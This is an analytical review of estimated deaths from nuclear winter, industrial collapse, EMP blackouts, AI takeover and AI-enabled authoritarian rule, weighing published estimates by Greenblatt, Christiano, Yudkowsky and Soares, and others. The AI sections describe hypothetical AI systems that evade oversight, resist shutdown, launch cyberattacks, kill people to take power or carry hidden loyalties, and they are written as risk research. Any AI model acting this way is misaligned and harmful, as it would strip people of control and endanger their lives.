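Resilient foods are ones that people could still produce in the cold and dark. They include seaweed, crops that tolerate cool weather, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. The plan also requires 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area roughly the size of Mexico. In a population of 8 billion, the measures would reduce the number without food from 6.8 billion to 2.6 billion if trade stopped, and to zero if it continued.

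These results show what is physically possible, and Rivers and colleagues call the shares an upper limit on survival. The estimates leave out continuing conflict, economic collapse, frozen pipes and the loss of fertiliser. They also assume $30 million to $300 million of preparation and a fast, well-organised response from governments that have just been through a nuclear war. Counting only the worst month makes the estimates more pessimistic, because people can survive one bad month, but this probably matters less than the omissions. Most of the team work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops and promotes resilient foods, so independent checks would be valuable.

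### Losing electricity and industry

A worldwide loss of electricity would stop the factories that make fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, though it would not reduce sunlight. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, a pandemic so deadly that power workers stay at home, and coordinated cyberattacks. AI systems attempting a takeover might also launch such cyberattacks.

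Researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells and measured how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with fertiliser, manure, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then predicted what would happen to yields if supplies of the industrial inputs stopped. In the first year, while farmers ration their stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent below normal. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia would lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

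The method treats a farm that suddenly loses its tractors like one that never had any, although farmers who have always worked without machinery own draught animals and hand tools and know how to use them. The model also leaves out modern crop varieties for lack of data, and Moersdorf and colleagues think this omission makes their estimate of the losses too low.

They do not estimate deaths. The long-run loss they predict is close to the 50 percent fall in crop calories in the largest India–Pakistan war modelled by Xia and colleagues, who estimated between zero and 2.5 billion famine deaths from that war, depending on how food was shared. Sharing would be harder without power for railways, ports, water pumps and payments. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that lower yields alone would reduce most countries' food imports by 25 to 50 percent. Many resilient foods would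 also be unavailable, because making sugar from wood or protein from gas requires working factories. The main defence would be farming methods that need no industry.

### Would a long blackout kill 90 percent of Americans?

Many articles and videos claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 percent of Americans. They usually describe a blackout caused by an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that damages electronics and power grids. The Blaze's *For the Record Understanding the Threat of EMP* (2016) attributed the figure to the commission Congress had set up to study the EMP threat.

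The estimate that 90 percent of Americans would die within a year of an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack comes from a novel, *One Second After*. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described the book, then unpublished, at a hearing on 10 July 2008 and asked William Graham, chair of the EMP commission, whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range," according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). He gave no calculation. He said that the country had no experience of such a loss, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people at most, a tenth of the population.

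The claim has changed as it has spread. Lead Stories' *Fact Check Leaked Intelligence Report Is Not From Homeland Security Not Secret* (2023) describes a video in which the deaths occur within weeks, while Townhall's *Yeah, About That ICE Arrest at San Francisco Airport* (2025) gives a period of a few years. By contrast, The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019) says the commission's own reports found that "millions" could die.

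Graham's comparison with a rural economy is weak. The United States had about 30 million people around 1860, but settlers had not yet farmed much of the Great Plains, so the land could have fed more. The harvest models don't support 90 percent either. In the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modeled, Americans would have 71 percent more food than in 2010 if the country stopped exporting food and people ate half the animal feed. If harvests then fell by 75 percent, the worst regional figure from Moersdorf and colleagues, about 43 percent of the 2010 supply would remain. Americans had nearly twice the 1,911 kcal minimum in 2010, so the remaining food would feed more than half of them even after normal waste.

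A toll of 90 percent would therefore require food to rot on farms, or water, medicine and public order to fail almost everywhere for months. Graham agreed that a typical city has about three days' food, so a long failure of transport could kill a very large number of people. The number would depend on how quickly people restored some trucks, pumps and generators, and neither the novel nor Graham's answer establishes how long that would take. If the blackout affected only the United States, other countries could also send food, fuel and equipment.

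## AI takeover: estimates of the share of people who would die

Published estimates of the share of people who would die in an AI takeover range from about half to nearly everyone. These are personal judgements, because nobody knows what the AI systems would be able to do or what goals they would have, so nobody can define the shock that a model would start from. Models of famine and blackout, by contrast, start from a defined shock, such as a quantity of soot or the loss of fertiliser.

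The estimates concern future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown for such a takeover to be possible.

### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in autumn 2025. He guesses that a takeover would, on average, kill about half of the people then alive, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He called the work "pretty low-effort notes" and, when a forum's editors later featured it, regretted that they had nothing better to choose.

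His definition of death is broader than a demographer's. It includes altering people's minds without their consent until they are extremely different people, and scanning someone's brain and running it as software (uploading) if the person would object even after reflection. Extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human, in this broad sense, within 300 years.

The takeover itself could kill people, because mass killing might help AI systems seize or keep power. Earlier failed attempts could kill more. Greenblatt thinks anything from almost nobody to most of humanity could die this way. His average estimate is that 25 percent of people would die, and he puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent. He expects weaker AI systems to kill more people, because resistance would be a greater threat to them.

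After a takeover, AI systems might build factories and power plants so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the planet of living things. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AI systems gave human survival no weight. Allowing for the chance that they would give it some weight, he estimates a 25 percent chance that a large share of people die from this industrial expansion, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.

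The third cause is AI systems with goals that specifically involve killing people or changing them against their will, perhaps because people featured heavily in their training. Greenblatt gives this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths, including a 4 percent chance of extinction.

### Why keeping people alive would be cheap

AI systems could move people into shelters before making the planet unliveable. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay their expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that planned to spread across many galaxies, the delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. Preserving the Earth's environment would reduce them more than building shelters would, but probably still by less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce them by a trillionth.

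An AI would therefore need to give human survival only a tiny weight for people to survive. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would give at least this much weight at about 85 percent, and the chance that a tiny weight would not be enough at about 20 percent. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or several AI systems might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68 percent chance that people survive the expansion, and so a 32 percent chance that they do not. He reduces the 32 percent to 25 percent because some AI systems might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

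The tiny weight could come from training or from the prospect of a reward. Greenblatt suggests that aliens or other AI systems might reward an AI for sparing humanity, including through "acausal trade", a proposed bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he said about 60 percent of his optimism depended on trade. This is weak support for optimism, because nobody has observed any of these trading partners.

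### How 25 percent extinction becomes 50 percent expected deaths

The chances of extinction from the three causes add up to slightly less than 25 percent. Greenblatt estimates that an average of 35 percent of people die in takeovers that don't cause extinction.

| Result of a takeover | Probability | Average share who die | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 25% | 100% | 25% |
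| Some people survive | 75% | 35% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | | About 50% |

In a population of 8 billion, this comes to about 4 billion expected deaths. Greenblatt does not show how he reached 35 percent, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. They imply that, where some people survive, industrial expansion kills an average of about 16 percent of people, the takeover 21 percent and hostile goals 3 percent. If these three causes are independent, together they kill about 36 percent.

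He has revised his estimates considerably. In an earlier discussion below the essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then lowered it to about 20 percent. After publishing his notes, he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent and the chance of something close to extinction to about 25 percent. If the second figure also refers to industrial expansion and nothing else changed, the expected share of people killed would rise to almost 60 percent.

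### Christiano on dying and having a bad future

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate probabilities for people dying and for humanity having a bad future, because people kept asking him for a single probability of doom. The table rearranges his figures into outcomes that do not overlap. The figures cover roughly the first ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

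| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Most people survive, but something else permanently damages humanity's future | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano puts the probability of doom at 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on how doom is defined. In more than half of the futures he counts as permanently bad, most people are still alive. He warned readers that the numbers are very rough and should be treated as having half a significant figure.

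Christiano thus expects most people to die in about half of takeovers, which matches Greenblatt's average. The agreement adds little evidence, because both rely on the same arguments about trade and about how few resources it would take to keep people alive. But they emphasise different dangers, and Christiano thinks the most likely cause of death would be fighting between AI systems. AI systems at war might seize resources that people need to live, because a few days' delay could decide the war, whereas it would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals.

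### Yudkowsky and Soares on why everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, to kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It would have a use for the energy in sunlight and in living things, and its goals would give it no reason to leave either alone. It would also have a reason to remove people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence.

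An AI that could easily keep people alive would still need a reason to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so easily. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

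Christiano and Greenblatt largely agree about a completely indifferent AI, but they doubt that an AI would be so indifferent. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on many minor goals, including the welfare of animals they barely care about. He expects an AI's goals to be similarly messy, and says he could see the chance that it has some concern for people falling to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent.

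Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that cared a little about humans would probably care in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, they imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of its resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it might edit people to suit its other goals, much as kind-hearted humans might edit painful parasites out of nature. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace people with an improved imitation.

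Another objection is that an AI with a small preference for keeping people alive might still not act on it. One of Greenblatt's critics gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Similarly, saving the Earth might mean giving up a whole galaxy, and an AI could prefer the galaxy even if it would rather have people than not, other things being equal. Greenblatt replies that the preference he means is a willingness to give up a fixed fraction of one's resources, however large the absolute amount. People sometimes behave this way, but whether a superintelligence would is an open question.

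Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely an AI is to give human survival a small weight of the right kind. The table varies this likelihood and keeps Greenblatt's assumption that such a weight would be enough in 80 percent of cases.

| Chance of a small weight on human survival | Chance that industrial expansion kills most people |
|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt's main estimate) | 32% |
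| 50% | 60% |
| 35% (Greenblatt's later figure, without trade) | 72% |
| 15% (the upper figure of one critic) | 88% |

No experiment on current AI systems can settle which row is right. Near-certainty that everyone dies is hard to justify, because it requires confidence that no training process would leave an AI with any concern for people. But 85 percent looks too high to anyone who thinks payments from aliens are unlikely, since without them the toll in Greenblatt's own figures is well above half.

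*The problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argues more generally that most goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life. It also warns against treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because nobody can predict the specifics. This is fair, but counting possible goals does not show how likely each one is either. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for pleasing people, so the resulting goals are not a random draw from all possible goals.

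### Could an AI manage without people?

AI systems need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people currently supply all of them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself. Its chips would last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. An AI could practise these skills in advance, but people would notice a secret chip factory more easily than they would notice the AI planning.

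This is a good argument against sudden extinction soon after an AI escapes control, but a weaker one against extinction later. AI systems that had taken over could keep the engineers at work until robots could do their jobs. Companies might also hand over power plants and factories long before any takeover, and then the AI would have nothing to hide. In either case, only people with a part in the supply chain would be safe, and only while they were useful.

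### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that an AI takeover would kill either few people or almost everyone. If AI systems started boiling the oceans, he expects that people would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids would keep deaths low until they failed, and then deaths would rise steeply.

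He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He argues that a superintelligence able to kill billions could probably kill all of humanity many times over, so it would stop halfway only if it had an unlikely balance of abilities and goals.

Levin gives probabilities for three outcomes. He does not say what share of people die in each, but the midpoints below reproduce his result.

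| Outcome | Probability | Assumed share who die | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| Between 1 and 99 percent die | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Less than 1 percent die | 63% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| All outcomes | 100% | | About 33% |

Levin reports an expected death toll of 89 percent of people "conditional on takeover", which he calls significantly higher than Greenblatt's estimate. This figure excludes the 63 percent of cases in which hardly anyone dies. Over all outcomes, his expected toll is 33 percent, and dividing that by the remaining 37 percent of cases gives 89 percent.

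This calculation assumes that every takeover kills more than 1 percent of humanity, but the dispute is about whether a takeover could leave nearly everyone alive. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers with few deaths, the conditional figure would fall to 70 percent. If 20 were, it would fall to 58 percent, not far from Greenblatt's. Levin's probabilities are closer to Greenblatt's than the headline figures suggest.

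The case for two peaks is also less secure than the airliner comparison implies, because aircraft passengers all undergo the same impact, while people live in many different places and conditions. About a fifth of Cambodia's population died under the Khmer Rouge, which had complete control of the country, and Kazakhstan's famine killed a similar share. An AI might be much more thorough than these governments, but the toll could well fall between the peaks if its takeover attempt was destructive but failed, or if it fought other AI systems to a standstill.

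Nuclear war could also produce an intermediate death toll, and one of Greenblatt's readers suggested that AI systems might provoke one in order to weaken humanity. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of people and saw no strong argument that the nuclear winter would kill far more. In Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, 80 percent of people would have no food if trade stopped, so his guess depends on milder cooling or on someone organising food supplies.

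### Vermeer on why extinction is hard to cause

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test whether AI could kill everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he concludes that this would be very hard, though not impossible, because people are adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and judged that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors.

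They did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

The difference between killing 99.99 percent of people and killing everyone matters greatly for humanity's long-term future but barely changes the death toll. If one person in 10,000 survived in each scenario that Greenblatt's estimate counts as extinction, expected deaths would fall by about 200,000, out of 4 billion. Vermeer's argument is therefore compatible with very high estimates of deaths.

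The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, disputed Vermeer's starting point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI would first need to gain control, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction, and would then have unlimited time to cause extinction. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender.

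The example supports the claim that conquest can kill few people, but it leaves out deaths after the surrender. During the occupation, the Germans and their collaborators deported more than 100,000 Dutch Jews to their deaths. That was about 1 percent of the Dutch population and roughly ninety times the death toll in Rotterdam. An estimate of deaths from AI takeover must also include those that occur after people surrender.

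The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three that Vermeer's team examined. This is true, but it doesn't show that another method would work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in remote places would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster doesn't explain this. The paper gives no probabilities.

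### Coups and other reference classes

A forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question, instead of reasoning step by step. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff assembled several such classes for AI more capable than people, including dangerous inventions, the effect of humans on other species, and the power of governments and companies. Combining them in different ways gave average probabilities of 0.03 to 4 percent for human extinction by 2070 and 16 to 26 percent for AI control of the resources people now hold.

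On these figures, AI control is at least four times as likely as extinction. But the result depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The share of species that died out after more capable ones appeared ranges from zero to 67 percent, and the highest figures come from animals that encountered humans. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can pick the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on.

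Greenblatt cites coups as a reason to expect fewer deaths from the takeover itself. De Bruin's *Will there be blood?* (2019) reports that just under half of coup attempts kill anyone, and that plotters have incentives to avoid bloodshed. Soldiers are less likely to accept a new leader who has just ordered them to fire on their colleagues.

His critics answer that coup leaders need a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt responds that rulers who live on mineral wealth need few of their citizens, and that killing can still be a mistake for anyone gaining power quietly, because it would alert people and provoke a response. By the time the AI could kill without that risk, it might already have control and gain little from killing.

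This argument is reasonable for an AI that is patient and has no serious rivals, but it applies less well to one that expects people to shut it down soon or is racing another AI. Greenblatt allows for such cases, since his average toll of 25 percent for the takeover is far higher than that of any recorded coup.

Coup statistics also cover only a short period around each coup. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* defines deaths as people killed during a coup or as a direct result, including executed leaders and plotters. For the 1979 coup in Equatorial Guinea, that would include Macías, who was executed, but not the children who later died of preventable diseases under Obiang. Coup statistics therefore offer some evidence about deaths during a takeover, but almost none about deaths from industrial expansion or neglect afterwards.

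### The conquest of the Americas

People who expect a takeover to be deadly often cite the European conquest of the Americas. Yudkowsky uses it to argue against the hope that an AI would trade with people instead of dispossessing them. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. Another writer in the discussion of Soares's essay notes that the colonial powers took control even though they constantly fought each other. Competition between AI systems might not protect people either.

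The conquest is a much poorer guide to how many people would die. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa killed most of the victims, who had no immunity to them. War, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. The conquerors did not plan most of these epidemics or understand how they spread. AI systems carry no infections, so a similar toll would require a deliberate attack or another kind of unintended harm, such as damage from industrial expansion.

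The share of the population that died is also unknown, because nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. Estimates of the population that year range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. The table is based on an assumed low of about 6 million Native Americans in the seventeenth century.

| Assumed population in 1492 | Decline to 6 million |
|---|---|
| 8 million | 25% |
| 60 million | 90% |
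| 100 million | 94% |

Greenblatt estimates what share of the people alive at the time of an AI takeover would be killed by it. Even a reliable figure for the population decline after 1492 would not measure the equivalent share. The decline took place over more than a century, so everyone alive in 1492 would have died by the end of it anyway, and part of the decline comes from births that never happened.

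Survivors of the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are also hard to compare with survivors of an AI takeover. Spanish rulers treated native people brutally but had a reason to keep them alive, because they depended on native labour and tribute. AI systems would have a similar reason only until machines could do the same work.

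## AI-enabled authoritarian rule and gradual disempowerment: deaths and welfare

Governments have always needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. If AI systems could replace people in all these roles, a small group might rule without most people's cooperation, or governments and companies might stop serving people even though no one planned it. Most people could survive either change. The death toll would depend largely on how much those in control still did to keep everyone else healthy.

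### Ruling without soldiers and officials

A would-be dictator needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or carry out other orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leadership. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale that no opponent could match.

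Such a coup might kill few people, as many past coups have. The greater danger would come afterwards, because the AI systems that replaced the soldiers would also make the new rulers hard to remove. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government today can't do too much harm to the families from which it recruits its police and army. A government with automated forces would not have this constraint.

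### Why governments might stop investing in people

Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on a slower process that does not require a coup. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because they depend on human labour. As AI replaces that labour, governments would draw more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they would gain less from a healthy and educated population. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws that few people could understand.

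Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of gradual disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in how anyone uses the rest. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making goods that only people need. Kulveit and colleagues think this could even end in extinction, but they don't estimate how many people would die or how likely each outcome is.

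Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series The Intelligence Curse, which compares AI revenue with oil revenue. A state funded by oil can neglect its people's health, as Equatorial Guinea did, though Oman did not. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army and has to prepare for the oil running out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

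Norway is also Drago and Laine's main example of a country that avoided the problem. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it now has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person. They doubt that many countries could copy it.

### Sharing or repression

Rulers have sometimes shared wealth because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. This may explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. But if surveillance and armed drones made revolt hopeless, rulers would lose this reason to share.

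In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) mathematically model a state controlled by owners of capital, who decide how many tasks to automate. More automation raises the owners' share of national income and lowers the workers' share, which makes a revolt more likely. Each worker decides whether to give up a wage and join a revolt that succeeds only if enough others join. If it succeeds, the owners lose their capital permanently.

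The state can reduce the risk of revolt by repressing workers or by sharing income with them, which means taxing incomes to pay for public services that workers would lose if they revolted. In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output because an army and police force are expensive at any level of automation. Sharing costs more as automation advances, since workers earn less and need more public services to stay content. As a hypothetical example, repression might always cost 10 percent of output, while sharing costs 4 percent when machines do a third of the work and 15 percent when they do nearly all of it. A state that cared only about the owners' income would then share at first and switch to repression later.

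Acemoglu and colleagues find that the economy ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners eventually gain from backing a coup. Historically, the Mexican state used force when miners feared losing their jobs to machines, while the United States responded to coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners.

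The model does not include health or deaths, and it assumes the state does not care about workers. It also appears to conflict with Eibl and Hertog's finding, because a stronger threat of revolt leads to more repression in the model but led to more welfare spending in the Gulf. Oil states may have been able to afford this spending easily because they had small populations and large revenues. If AI removed the threat of revolt altogether, rulers would need neither welfare nor violence to stay in power, so fewer people might die from shootings and more from neglect.

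### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson takes the danger of coups seriously but is less worried about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. He adds that if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that, if developers can make AI systems do what people want, all humans being disempowered is about ten times less likely than power becoming extremely concentrated among a few people.

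This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but much less reassuring about the death toll. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and the others would depend on whoever controlled the state. Someone who lives entirely on state payments can't replace that income if the payments stop, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

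The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) offers a political remedy: people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. This would work as long as elections continued to decide who governs, but the people most worried about coups and disempowerment expect elections to lose that power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to gradual scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised against new technologies before, and governments have changed course. He expects AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the most capable systems exist, because people will act on what they expect AI to do. Such opposition could prevent disempowerment, but a conflict could kill far more people than neglect would.

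Another reason for optimism is that looking after people could become very cheap relative to national income. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year is 4.3 times as large after 30 years. Health care that took 10 percent of national income at the start would then take 2.3 percent, if its cost stayed the same. Even mildly benevolent rulers might pay that, unless competition for land and energy had made necessities much more expensive. But rulers can fail to provide even cheap care, as Equatorial Guinea's long neglect of malaria shows.

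### Forecasts of democracies turning authoritarian

In May and June 2026, researchers asked a panel of AI experts and successful forecasters how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit index they used currently classifies only China and Russia, of the ten, as authoritarian. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected little change overall.

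Experts gave different forecasts for a world in which AI progresses rapidly and by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In that world, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would. Experts who gave higher probabilities argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

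The forecast is based on opinions about a rare event, and its result depends partly on the index used. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that also grades political systems, has classified India as an autocracy for several years, and its *Democracy Report 2026* finds that most people in the world already live in autocracies. The forecast also does not estimate how long authoritarian rule would last or how many people it would kill, so evidence on those questions has to come from existing governments.

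### Democracy and famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores it risks losing the next election. The contrast between China and India supports his argument. Chinese officials were afraid to report deaths during the Great Leap Forward, while India has had no famine on a comparable scale since independence in 1947.

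Critics point to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Whether these are counterexamples depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial". They weaken the claim that democracy always prevents famine, but none killed nearly as many people as the famines in China or Ukraine.

Sen also recognised that democracies can let people die in less visible ways. With Jean Drèze, he compared India's death rate in the mid-1980s, 12 per 1,000 a year, with China's rate of 7. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million deaths a year. Over eight years, India's extra deaths would exceed 30 million, a common estimate of the toll of China's famine. Elections seem better at preventing sudden disasters that make the news than at reducing everyday deaths from poverty.

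### What happens to health when countries democratise

*The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000, and remained so, with countries that stayed autocratic. It matched each new democracy to a weighted mix of autocracies with similar income, education, urbanisation and child mortality. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in the comparison group. This figure excludes deaths from HIV, because foreign donors paid for much of HIV treatment under both kinds of government.

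The benefit of democracy was greatest for diseases whose treatment requires a working health system. Over 20 years, the average country's gain in democratic experience was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths from heart disease and 9 percent fewer from tuberculosis. There was no clear effect on deaths from HIV, diabetes or childbirth. Bollyky and colleagues think elections push governments to fund care that donors neglect, and governments spent more on health as they became more democratic.

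Democratisation may not explain all of the gain in life expectancy. Life expectancy was already 0.3 percent higher in the first year after the transition, which is very fast for an effect that is supposed to come through hospitals and prevention. Countries often democratise while much else is changing, and some of those changes may have improved health independently. But the life-expectancy figures exclude deaths from war and natural disasters, so the comparison leaves out some of the worst things that autocracies do.

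Bollyky and colleagues also removed each component of their democracy index in turn. When they removed free and fair elections, the index's link with heart disease, tuberculosis and road deaths was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that elections may be essential to the health benefit. But the heart disease result only narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold (the study used a stricter 1 percent), so this evidence is suggestive at best. Templin, Dieleman and colleagues also found that free elections explained most of the link between democracy and wider health coverage, a link that was strongest in poor countries.

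The closest available evidence on AI-enabled authoritarian rule comes from countries that lost democratic freedoms. *Autocratization and universal health coverage* (Wigley, Bollyky and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 low- and middle-income countries that began to lose these freedoms between 2000 and 2010 with 119 countries that did not. In the 17 countries, life expectancy and health coverage were worse than expected, and people had to pay more for care themselves. The comparison with AI-enabled rule is limited because rulers in these countries still depended on human workers and soldiers.

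*Democracy Matters for Child Health* notes that a few earlier studies found democracy had little or no effect on health and pointed to other factors such as national income. How a country becomes democratic also seems to matter, since child mortality falls after transitions led by protest rather than violence. *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* adds that some nominal democracies offer voters little real accountability.

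*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* finds that more democratic countries had lower excess mortality. Some researchers had thought that autocracies handled the pandemic better because they could impose restrictions quickly. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to earlier studies' use of reported COVID-19 deaths, which are a less complete measure than excess mortality.

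### Autocracies where people live long

Some autocracies have greatly improved their people's health. Life expectancy in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda rose by at least 10 years between 1996 and 2016, although part of Rwanda's gain was recovery from the 1994 genocide. In 1970, life expectancy in Cuba was 4.7 years higher than expected for its level of development, according to data from Bollyky and colleagues.

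These successes may be hard to repeat under AI-enabled rule. The four African and Asian governments relied heavily on foreign aid, which would shrink if the donor countries became authoritarian too. Cuba's advantage had fallen to 3.5 years by 2016, as heart disease and other chronic illnesses came to matter more than infections. Still, the successes show that rulers who want a healthy population can have one without elections, and any estimate of deaths under AI-enabled rule has to allow for this.

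### A small rise in a country of 100 million

Suppose 900,000 people die each year in a country of 100 million (9 per 1,000), and a new authoritarian government lets health care deteriorate. If the death rate rises by 5 to 10 percent, 45,000 to 90,000 more people die each year.

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age, so a 10 percent higher risk at every age is like being about a year older, and it lowers life expectancy by about a year. The same rule can convert the 3 percent gain in life expectancy after democratisation, from the research on democracy, into a change in death rates. If a 15-year-old can expect to live another 60 years, 3 percent is 1.8 years, and losing that gain would mean a 17 percent rise in death rates.

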